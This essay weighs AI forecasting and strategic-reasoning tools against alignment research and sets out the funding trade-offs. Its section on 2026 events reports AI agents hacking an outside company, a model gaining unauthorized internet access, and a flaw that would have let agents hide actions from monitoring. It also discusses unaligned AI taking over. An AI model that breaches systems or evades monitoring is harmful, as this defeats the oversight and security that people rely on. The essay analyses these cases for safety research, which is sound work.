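Forecasters need data that governments are often in the best position to collect. In the tournament described in the Metaculus review, 34% of the winning bot makers had their systems look up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the others did. Among the winners, careful base rate calculation was also associated with higher scores. Past cases are easy to find for share prices or elections, but many records of accidents with advanced AI are held inside the companies where they happened.

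Suppose an official asks how likely it is that an AI agent will break into an outside company's computers in the next six months. A forecaster would want to know how often this has happened, how many agents were running at the time, and how often someone stopped an attempt. Incident reports supply the number of past break-ins and some of the stopped attempts. After the six months, they also show whether a break-in happened, so that someone can score the forecast.

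Several laws could produce such records:

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them.
- The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Its powers to enforce those companies' duties began in August 2026.
- Audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 could show whether developers follow the safety procedures they have announced, which a forecaster can't learn from the companies' own statements.

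Incident reports are much more useful to forecasters if the law defines an incident precisely and keeps the definition stable, and if the regulator estimates how many incidents go unreported. These details matter less for enforcement, but without them forecasters can mistake a change in reporting for a change in risk. Suppose there are 12 serious incidents every year, and developers report a quarter of them before the law takes effect and all of them afterwards. Reports would rise from 3 to 12 a year, and a forecaster that treated them as a count of all incidents would wrongly conclude that AI had become four times as dangerous.

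Forecasters also need access to the data. Companies give regulators a lot of information in confidence, often for good reason, since a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. A regulator could still publish quarterly counts of each type of incident without naming the companies. It could also run an AI forecaster on its own computers, give it the confidential reports, and publish only the probabilities and, later, their scores.

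## Strategic advice and the argument from avoidable mistakes

A minister who learns that a rival government will probably reject a treaty on AI still has to decide what to do. Strategic advice covers her options, what each would lead to, and how other people would respond. A forecaster answers a question someone has already asked, such as how likely the rival is to sign by June, while an adviser might suggest a different proposal, such as letting inspectors visit one data center in each country.

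A new option can be worth more than a perfect forecast about the old ones. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to propose a treaty to a rival. A signed treaty is worth 100 to her, a public refusal is worth −20, and she puts the chance of a signature at 10%. Proposing the treaty is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so she does nothing. If she knew the rival's answer in advance, she would propose the treaty only when the rival was going to sign, so the forecast would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. Now suppose an adviser suggests proposing inspections instead. If accepted inspections are worth 30, refused ones are worth 0, and the chance of acceptance is 50%, the suggestion is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, even without a forecast.

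Good advice also depends on what the person wants, whereas a forecast can be the same for everyone. An adviser can therefore mislead the minister without making any false predictions, for example by assuming she cares more about the next election than about the treaty.

### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought has sketched two tools that go beyond forecasting. One would automate open-source intelligence, the work of figuring out what is happening from public information. Someone who reads that an AI company has postponed a model could click on the story and see several possible explanations, each with evidence from the company's accounts, past behavior and public statements. The tool would be weakest where the important facts are secret, and it would give people another reason to be careful about what they reveal.

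The other tool automates scenario planning, in which a group works through several ways that a situation could develop. Organisations usually do this in workshops that take up a lot of experts' time. Forethought's version has five steps:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible action, such as delaying approval of a new AI model by six months. She settles any missing details or asks the system to try several versions.
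2. The system identifies the people and organisations that matter and researches them.
3. Language models play these actors and decide what each would do. A "game master" model judges the results, and the story moves forward in time.
4. The system repeats the whole story hundreds of times.
5. It looks for patterns, and the user can ask how often each outcome occurred, which events made the difference, and what would happen if she changed her plan.

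Running the story many times does not correct the game master's mistakes. Suppose companies give in to a certain kind of pressure 30% of the time, but the game master has them do so 70% of the time. After 500 runs, the random error in the estimate is only about 2 percentage points, but the estimate is still about 40 points too high. The result looks precise, and the user has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

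Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible and could be useful even without much validation, because it would make people consider more possibilities. Commercial systems in 2026 are mostly forecasters. The startup Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios about future regulation, which come closer to strategic advice, but there seems to be no public trial of whether such scenarios improve decisions.

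A foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's newsletter doubted that scenarios on demand would replace what matters most in a workshop, since much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If officials leave the thinking to a computer, they may lose the skill and may treat the four options on the screen as the only ones. The reply was that a good tool should help organisations do more scenario planning, not do it for them. The practitioner wondered whether a busy department would use the time saved for more planning or for something else. Whether the tool supports officials' judgment or replaces it may depend as much on the department's workload as on the software.

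### How to score advice

The Forecasting Research Institute scores an adviser by replaying decisions in a computer game, but governments can't replay real decisions. To evaluate scenarios, Forethought suggests running them on past situations and comparing the near-term events in them with expert forecasts.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman), published by RAND and Metaculus, describes a method that combines scenario planning with crowd forecasting. An AI adviser could use the same method. If it warns that a strict law would drive AI companies abroad, it could also predict how many will open foreign offices within six months. A wrong prediction would count against its reasoning long before anyone could judge the law. Someone else should choose the questions, because the adviser could choose easy ones.

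In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden also proposes testing the people who receive advice. Researchers would study forecasts of events one to twelve months away. In some experiments, people and AI systems would work together to forecast as well as they could. In others, a "red team" would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and the researchers would see whether its users noticed. If users accepted terrible short-term forecasts, nobody should assume that they could spot bad advice about the next decade. Finnveden wants the experiments to produce lessons that people can understand and that might carry over to longer-term questions, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to be reliable.

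### The argument from avoidable mistakes

In tennis, an unforced error is a mistake that a player makes without pressure from the opponent. Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover, and most of the risk of human extinction, comes from errors of this kind. The argument has four premises:

1. Almost nobody with much power wants a catastrophe.
2. Powerful people who understood the risks would make safer choices.
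3. AI tools can give them that understanding in time.
4. They can then act on it, alone or together.

Finnveden wrote in 2024 that his probability of an AI takeover "would more than halve" if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's judgment, but it helps explain why some people rank strategic advice highly, since few other projects in AI safety could plausibly halve the risk.

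However, the estimate is about what people believe, and a tool can only make accurate beliefs more likely. In a hypothetical case, the risk of takeover is 20% overall, but 8% if leaders have well-calibrated beliefs. Better tools raise the chance that leaders will have such beliefs from 10% to 20%. The overall risk then falls from 20% to about 18.7%, a reduction of a fifteenth, which is far less than a half. That could still be an excellent return on a small budget.

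Even this may be too generous, because a world whose leaders have accurate beliefs probably also has better institutions, which would account for some of the lower risk.

### When informed people still take the risk

The first premise seems right for nearly everyone in power, and Finnveden strongly suspects that this majority could stop the exceptions from causing extinction. Forethought adds that better reasoning tools would make it harder for malicious people to manipulate what others believe.

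The second premise is less secure, because people can agree on the size of a risk and disagree about whether to take it. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, an essay that otherwise favors reasoning tools, gives the example of people who want AI to speed up medicine before they or their relatives die. Suppose a seriously ill man has a 60% chance of surviving if a project waits for more safety work. Rushing the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise produce a cure, which raises his chance of surviving to 90%. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would be appalled by the 10% risk. Both have the facts right, so a better forecast would not settle their disagreement.

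Competition can also lead people to take a risk they would rather avoid. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both companies would prefer to pause together, but each does better by pausing only if the chance that its rival will pause too is more than two-thirds. A trusted adviser could help by showing each company that the other has seen the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. If racing alone were worth 5, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did. Like the rival countries in Carlsmith's example, they would then need an agreement as well as accurate beliefs.

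In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, and says these tools do not yet exist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge. A company that is privately worried learns from it that its rivals' staff are worried too, which is the information that matters in the first version of the example.

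The third premise requires leaders to receive good advice early enough, and to trust it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. An adviser that answers in ten minutes saves little time if the committee that has to act on the answer meets every three months. Forethought adds that an organisation may not adopt a tool that would benefit it, because someone inside has to risk their own reputation and budget on it.

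Distrust can be reasonable. Some organisations could use better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else, and Forethought worries that this would favour those who can afford the most computing power. Leaders may also suspect an AI company of training its adviser to play down the dangers of AI. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* fears that developers will do this and succeed.

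Tools for coordination, such as automated negotiators and systems that monitor compliance, address the fourth premise more directly. In the second version of the two-company example, a monitoring system could make an agreement enforceable, which a forecaster could not do. But neither company would sign unless it thought racing was dangerous, so forecasters and monitoring systems probably complement each other. Forethought accepts that deep disagreements about values might remain and AI progress might still be too fast.

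### Incidents, pauses and promises in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether better-informed people choose more safely. They provide less evidence about AI advisers, since nobody appears to have credited one with any of the decisions.

In July, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment and said that, apart from what they marked in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

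An inquiry like this gives rival companies and governments evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. However, the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report or see it before publication. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but not whether it was safe for OpenAI to carry on.

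The same gap appeared in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

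OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet in September. The company blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on October 1. This supports the second premise to some extent, because OpenAI learned of a danger in its own systems and stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. But OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened, whereas the argument from avoidable mistakes depends on leaders responding to warnings about catastrophes that haven't happened yet, which people usually find much less persuasive.

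Anthropic's delay two months later was closer to that. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security had not improved enough. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance. Smaller experiments continued, so it would recover some of the lost time.

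Amodei does not expect such choices to spread by example alone, and wrote that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier while showing other companies that responsible practices are possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages them to race. If he is right, a well-informed company can make the race worse while acting carefully by its own standards.

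AI laboratories' attempts to slow down together have produced more statements than restrictions. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), published four days later, lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. The chief executives who want a slower pace already know far more about their own models than an AI adviser could tell most officials, yet their proposals depend on their rivals slowing down too. For AI companies, the argument's fourth premise now looks weaker than its second.

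It is harder to tell which premise fails for governments. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the talks should help prevent misunderstandings, but that the two countries' interests will not always coincide. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Evidence that the risk is higher than he thinks might change his mind, but better evidence would make no difference if he already accepts that the risk is high and considers leadership worth it.

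### Could better reasoning postpone alignment?

*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* makes the boldest claim for reasoning tools: it suggests that massively improving collective reasoning and coordination could be a higher priority than technical alignment. A society that reasoned and coordinated well enough would refuse to build AI it could not control. It could then "sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary", while continuing to use safer systems.

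Reasoning tools can make alignment research more valuable, rather than only substituting for it, if they give researchers more time. Suppose 50 researchers are working on alignment, and the total work needed is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1,000 researcher-years. The table shows what happens if better collective reasoning delays superintelligence. All the figures are invented.

| Years before superintelligence | Chance of solving alignment first | Gain from one more researcher |
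|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 1 point |
| 15 | 75% | 1.5 points |
| 20 or more | 100% | None |

When alignment researchers have between 5 and 15 years to finish their work, each additional year makes another researcher more useful, so the reasoning tools and alignment research are complements. With 20 years, the existing team is sure to finish, so another researcher adds nothing. The claim that alignment research becomes less important therefore depends on a very long delay. If society gains only a few years, it should want more alignment researchers, because the extra time gives them a better chance of finishing.

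The author acknowledges several difficulties. The necessary level of reasoning might be very high, and the tools might be hardest to introduce where they matter most, in international agreements and democratic oversight. Governments might need more power to prevent disasters, and citizens might need more power to stop governments from abusing theirs. Institutions also have something like an alignment problem, because people have to make them pursue the right aims and accept correction.

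In the comments on the essay, one reader compared AI with the internet. Someone who heard about the internet in 1980 might have expected it to transform coordination and decision-making, but it made both better in some ways and worse in others. The reader expected people who promote helpful uses of AI to have about as much influence as internet activists had. Another reader, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered a surprisingly cooperative place and said the trouble came when companies began to optimise for engagement and found that anger kept people on their sites. AI models that flatter their users could be an early sign of the same problem.

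The author agreed that current models would probably make things both better and worse, but gave three reasons to hope for more from AI. The heads of AI companies worry about causing extinction more than the heads of social media companies worry about harming the world. A few organisations control the most advanced AI, so it may be easier to steer. And much of the benefit could come from informing a small number of powerful people, which is easier than improving public debate as a whole. However, the few organisations that control advanced AI could also steer it towards their own interests.

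Another objection was that AI might improve too quickly for society to adopt the tools. The author accepted that the plan fails if progress is very fast, but argued that existing models could already do far more than people were using them for, and that applications requiring more advanced AI, such as international coordination, need far fewer users. Ministries could get an excellent adviser years before everybody has one. This is a good answer for problems that a few governments can solve, but it doesn't help much if voters have to accept the solution.

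The author thought that improving society in this way would be very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI, and that the two were "likely complementary". Two points from the discussion support this last claim. One reader said that sycophancy was probably the biggest obstacle to using AI models as personal advisers, which makes it a priority for technical researchers. The author argued that an aligned AI still has to be aligned *to* something. People who used one to run a central bank would have to decide whose instructions it followed. It could follow another institution, with the usual problems of institutions, or some combination of everyone's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to construct.

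### Advisers that recommend slowing down

Wei Dai's proposal depends more heavily on alignment. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he suggests that AI systems that are good enough at strategy would recognise the danger of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. They could then persuade people to pause it and help them do so. This could appeal to someone who trusts AI systems of roughly human ability but doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence. Dai warns that if the first systems are not aligned, improving their strategic competence could backfire by making them better at taking over.

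Dai prefers AI systems that advise people to ones that refuse orders, because a company would probably treat a system that refused to do AI research as faulty and retrain it. Advice leaves the decision with people, so it has to persuade them. One commenter replied that many people already think building superintelligence now would be a mistake, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world.

Unlike these people, AI advisers could help rivals coordinate if the rivals all trusted the same advice. A different commenter expected strategic skill to improve along with AI's general abilities, but thought that shared trust would need deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. In the example of the two companies, if each has its own adviser, trained to suit its owner, a company that receives a warning learns little about what the other will do. If both rely on an adviser that outsiders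 have tested, each knows that its rival has received the same warning, and may become confident enough to pause.

Dai's plan may also take effect too late, because an adviser good enough to make the case for a pause may arrive only when AI is close to human level. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause would be harder to achieve then than now, although he expects it to be hard in either case. If he is right, a less capable adviser that leaders begin to use this year could do more good than a much better one that arrives when AI is close to human level.

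## Dividing people, money and computing power

Reasoning tools can make alignment research and AI governance more productive and still deserve only a small part of the safety budget. The best split between research and tools depends on how much a little more of each would add. Nobody has measured that, but Forethought and 80,000 Hours have published rough estimates of how many people should work on the tools.

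### Thirty percent or a few hundred

Forethought's figure of around 30% of people in existential-risk work is for now. It thinks the right share could easily be more than half once helpful AI applications matter more. Qureshi's figure is a few hundred more people. She writes for 80,000 Hours, which rates the work "sometimes recommended".

These estimates are closer than they look, because Forethought's share includes people who automate alignment research or build screening systems for dangerous pathogens, while Qureshi counts only reasoning and coordination tools. Suppose 3,000 people work on existential risk, and those who move into AI applications are spread evenly across Forethought's three clusters. Then 900 people would work on applications, and 600 of them would work on the kinds Qureshi counts, which is two or three times her figure rather than ten times.

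Forethought expects AI systems to do a growing share of important work, so a person who helps direct that labor may achieve more than one who does research by hand. It also thinks the area is underexplored, and that people can build different tools side by side, whereas people who go into politics often compete for the same few positions of influence.

Qureshi agrees that only a handful of projects exist and that many easy improvements remain. Her doubts are mostly about what newcomers would do. There are few jobs, so many people would have to start their own projects, with little evidence about which ones will be useful. She expects some of the work to achieve very little and some to do harm. She would therefore like a few people with good judgment to go first, though she accepts that she may be underrating the field.

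Both could be right, because Forethought is describing where the whole field should move and Qureshi is advising one person at a time. A field with a handful of projects could not usefully employ 600 people right away. How quickly it should grow depends on how many worthwhile tools nobody else would build soon.

### When a tool repays its builders

Suppose 20 people spend a year building a tool that raises the output of 1,000 alignment and governance researchers by 4%. The tool then adds the equivalent of 40 researcher-years of work every year. But somebody else would have built it eventually, so the builders can take credit only for the work it adds before then. They break even if they make the tool available six months earlier, because it then adds 20 researcher-years, as many as they spent building it. If they make it available nine months earlier, they add 30, but if they gain only three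 months, they add 10 and should have joined the researchers instead.

The tool might also help people who are making AI more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover. If it brings dangerous systems one week closer, 1,000 researchers each lose a week to prepare, or about 19 researcher-years in total. All the figures in the table are invented and are given in researcher-years.

| How much earlier the tool arrives | Research gained | Net gain after paying for 20 builder-years | Net gain if dangerous AI also arrives a week sooner |
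|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | −10 | −29 |
| 6 months | 20 | 0 | −19 |
| 9 months | 30 | 10 | −9 |
| 12 months | 40 | 20 | 1 |

One week of spillover moves the break-even point from six months to almost twelve. At nine months, the project breaks even only if it brings dangerous systems less than four days closer.

The 4% is an average over everyone in the field, including people who never use the tool. If only half of them use it, the tool has to make its users 8% more productive, and the trials with programmers don't show whether any reasoning tool does that for alignment researchers. The amount of safety research lost to building the tool is also uncertain. The estimate assumes that every builder would otherwise have been a typical safety researcher, but some might have worked in other fields. If half of them would never have worked on safety, the loss is 10 researcher-years and the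 project breaks even at three months.

Nineteen researcher-years may be too low an estimate of the loss, because the lost week is the last one before dangerous systems arrive, when the field will probably be larger than it is now. With 3,000 researchers, the loss would be 58 researcher-years. On the other hand, the calculation also leaves out the years of help that research finished early can give to colleagues.

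It works less well for tools that help people make decisions. If a forecast persuades governments to delay a dangerous system by a month, 1,000 researchers gain a total of 83 researcher-years. With about a one-in-four chance of success, a project that took 20 builder-years to produce that forecast would, on average, gain as much time as it used, even if no researcher ever used the forecast.

### What companies would build anyway

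Forethought estimates that deliberate effort gains from weeks for popular products to years for neglected ones. Because the effort breaks even at a gain of six months, the builders' choice of tool could matter more than how well they build it.

In its *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it expects companies to build general-purpose assistants that can search, reason and learn unfamiliar tasks without its help. It also expects companies to reduce gross factual errors, because customers notice them, to the point where mature research assistants generally stop inventing academic papers and court cases.

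Coefficient Giving expects companies to neglect subtle errors and biases that do not hurt sales. It wanted to fund tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether its explanations are true. To check an explanation, a researcher could ask a model to justify an answer, change the factor it cites, and see whether the answer changes too. Qureshi similarly argues that traders will pay for predictions about markets, but that there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to build tools for reasoning about ethics.

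A general literature tool for alignment researchers looks like a poor choice for safety funders, since drug companies already pay for its development. A tool that shows which alignment papers depend on the same untested assumption has far fewer potential customers, so it might arrive years later without safety funding.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways even a well-chosen project could make little difference. A charity may build something that a company was about to build, and the company may respond by investing elsewhere, so that progress soon returns to its old path. Automation may make the work very easy to copy. The underlying technology may also change, as when deep learning made earlier translation systems obsolete. But they argue that markets might take a year or two to adjust, and that a short lead can be valuable if it comes at a critical time. A project can also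 help its successors by attracting investment and building up knowledge, even if a rival overtakes it.

A tool that takes little time to build needs only a short lead to be worth building, but its lead probably will be short. The developer of the AI system that won the Metaculus Cup says he spent less than 150 hours on it, which is under a tenth of a working year. If his system were as useful as the invented tool, it would save that much time in about a day. But if one person can build such a system in a few weeks, somebody else can probably do it soon afterwards.

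Forethought expects reasoning tools to become even cheaper to build. A couple of years ago, the main limit on these tools was the quality of the underlying models. Forethought is now confident that people could build several very useful ones with existing models, but nobody has put in the work. As AI systems do more of that work, the main obstacles will be computing power, users' trust and ground truth.

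A funder who waits may therefore get the same software with far fewer builder-years. The best things to fund now are those that AI cannot speed up, such as collecting data on how people reason. If a team wants to train a future research assistant on a year of its own discussions, it has to record them for a year. A forecaster needs time to build a public record on questions about AI policy, and officials need time to learn how far to trust the forecaster.

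Waiting for everything to become cheap is also risky. Qureshi warns that good tools could reach decision-makers only after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Help for capabilities research

Coefficient Giving considered whether its grants might speed up dangerous AI, for example by producing useful training data or benchmarks that developers compete on. It judged the overall effect more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the projects applied AI rather than fundamentally improving models. Qureshi similarly argues that any extra excitement about AI will be insignificant beside the billions of dollars companies already invest.

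This argument is strong when applied to money. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI, and progress is proportional to spending. An extra $10 million would add as much progress as the companies make in 53 minutes, so 1,000 safety researchers would together lose about a tenth of a researcher-year.

But a cheap tool can have many users, including capabilities researchers. If they also become 4% more productive for the same nine months, and this speeds up AI progress by 4%, dangerous systems arrive 11 days sooner. Safety researchers then lose 30 researcher-years, which cancels everything they gained from the tool, and the project has still used 20 builder-years.

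The result is better if computing power is the main limit on AI progress. If a 4% gain in researchers' output speeds up progress by only 1%, the loss falls to 7.5 researcher-years and the project has a net gain of 2.5.

Spillover therefore depends much more on who uses a tool than on what it costs to build. An assistant that explains new machine-learning papers helps both sides, but a program that traces claims about an AI bill to their sources does almost nothing for someone training a larger model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think tools like automated negotiators could affect the pace of AI only by attracting investment to AI, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. They expect the net effect to be very small.

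The skills a tool requires also matter. Qureshi worries that work on forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which might help them disempower people. She considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion.

### Whether safety research gains as much

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor. In June 2026 they were still doing less work than the human staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

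The website VibeCodeHQ reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer's quarterly output of merged code had reached eight times its 2021–2025 level. But in a poll of 130 staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised output only about fourfold. One likely reason for the difference is that people have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company.

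Staff estimates like these deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report used an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the results were very weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up capabilities research well before fully automating it. Some of the danger could therefore come from assistants that still need a lot of human help.

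Counts of code and agent-hours don't show whether safety research gains as much as capabilities research, though both should benefit from better engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later. An agent with this skill can rerun a safety study on deception as easily as a capabilities study on faster training.

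Safety research may depend more than capabilities research on tasks that lack a clear score. Suppose AI makes 80% of capabilities work ten times faster, but only 60% of safety work. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research then speeds up 3.6 times and safety research 2.2 times. In the time capabilities researchers take to make what used to be a year's progress, safety researchers make about seven months' worth.

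A shortage of computing power could narrow the gap, because safety agents may be able to run many more of their experiments than capabilities agents can. Developers often need very large training runs to find out whether a new method improves their best models, whereas the agents that fixed known faults in Anthropic's August study trained a small model for half an hour at a time.

The companies do not assume that safety research will keep up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (other reports give a lower figure) quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research can keep up. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its figures in September.

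Avoiding AI would not help safety researchers, because capabilities researchers would keep using it. Carlsmith argues that refusing to use AI labor for safety would specifically slow the safety-related part of the economy, which is the opposite of what differential technology development aims for. The figures suggest that tool-builders should prioritize tools that help people check results or judge unclear evidence, since companies will improve coding agents anyway and this is the part of safety research most likely to fall behind.

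### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on its call for forecasting and reasoning projects. It closed the call on February 7, 2026, and less than three weeks later announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI risk. Forecasting projects may therefore have to compete directly with alignment and governance projects, which would have the benefit of making grantmakers compare them.

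Spending on technical safety has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025. The planned maximum for the forecasting and reasoning call is about 1% of the expected 2026 total.

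Other programs for reasoning tools are small or short. Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people to start pilot projects in 2025. In May, the free-speech organisation FIRE (2025) announced a grant program with the Cosmos Institute for open-source AI that helps people seek the truth. Cosmos Institute's *Fast Grants* gives successful applicants 90 days to build a working prototype. For alignment, by contrast, Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes a Future of Life Institute program that supports students for five years. For governance, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces the record of a large grant to a think tank.

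| What the money is for | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned in total, later reduced | 6 months to 2 years per project | Coefficient Giving |
| Fellowship on AI for human reasoning | $25,000–50,000 per person | 12 weeks | Future of Life Foundation |
| Truth-seeking AI | $1 million in cash and computing credits, typically $1,000–10,000 per grant | 90 days per project | Cosmos Institute |
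| Resolution, a new alignment organisation | $160 million | Not stated | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI, for public data on AI progress | $68 million | 3 years | Coefficient Giving |
| PhD students in AI existential safety | Tuition, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, and a $10,000 research fund | 5 years | Oregon State University |
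| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | 2 years | Longterm Wiki |

The shortest grants pay mainly for prototypes, which Forethought expects AI to make much cheaper. A team can build a working fact-checker during a 12-week fellowship, but that is too short to find out whether a ministry will trust it. If Forethought is right about how the obstacles are changing, funders should offer fewer prototype grants and more support for teams that spend years collecting data or working with officials.

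The table does not show the true split between tools and research. Investors put $22 million into Elicit in a single round, more than twice what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its whole call. Safety funders also pay people to do the kind of thinking that reasoning tools are meant to support. Epoch AI's data help forecasters, and a separate Coefficient Giving call for AI governance projects covers forecasting and research into how the risks might develop. Longview, which advises donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 toward work on several catastrophic risks, including advocacy on US AI policy, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

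For many projects, the main constraint is people rather than money. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Project Tailwind*, its search for people to start AI safety organisations, it calls top talent the bottleneck. EA Funds, which is launching a fund with about $1 million for early-stage AI projects, says the field lacks organisations and that good founders are hard to find.

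This means reasoning tools take more from alignment research than their budgets show, because Qureshi says the work calls for exactly this sort of person. Suppose two of the 20 builder-years come from a founder who could otherwise have started an alignment organisation, and each of those years is worth five ordinary ones. The tools then use the equivalent of 28 researcher-years instead of 20, and the break-even point moves from six months to more than eight. Forethought's argument that people can build tools in parallel is less persuasive if every tool needs a founder.

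However, the number of founders can grow. EA Funds argues that many people never try because they would face months of uncertain fundraising, and that whether a pilot goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000. A grant for a reasoning tool could therefore bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed in a safe job, while taking little away from alignment work.

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gave seven examples of gaps in the field, none of them an AI reasoning tool. It said there were many more gaps, so the omission is only weak evidence that the funder places little value on such tools. Two of the examples would support these tools indirectly. Better reporting of AI incidents would give forecasters data, and technology for verifying treaties would give governments a way to act on a warning.

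Money may soon become even less of a constraint. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, alignment research and work on reasoning tools will compete much less for grants and much more for people who can run organisations.

### Who directs the AI labor

AI companies can afford far more AI labor than most outside researchers. Help Net Security reports that the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each use more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside developers pay. Over 250 working days, that is $1.75 million per person. Coefficient Giving's entire $10 million call would cover that use for fewer than six people for a year. The funder now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, but an AI company can decide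 to move much more AI labor to safety.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, its agents do 3.1 workdays for each researcher workday, and an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a researcher's because agents need supervision and do a lot of minor work. If the company moved 10% of its agents' effort from capabilities to safety, it would add the equivalent of 31 safety researchers. That is nearly as much as the invented tool adds for the whole field, and it would slow capabilities research slightly instead of speeding it up. If ten people spent a year persuading the company to do this, the added safety work would match the time they spent in about four months.

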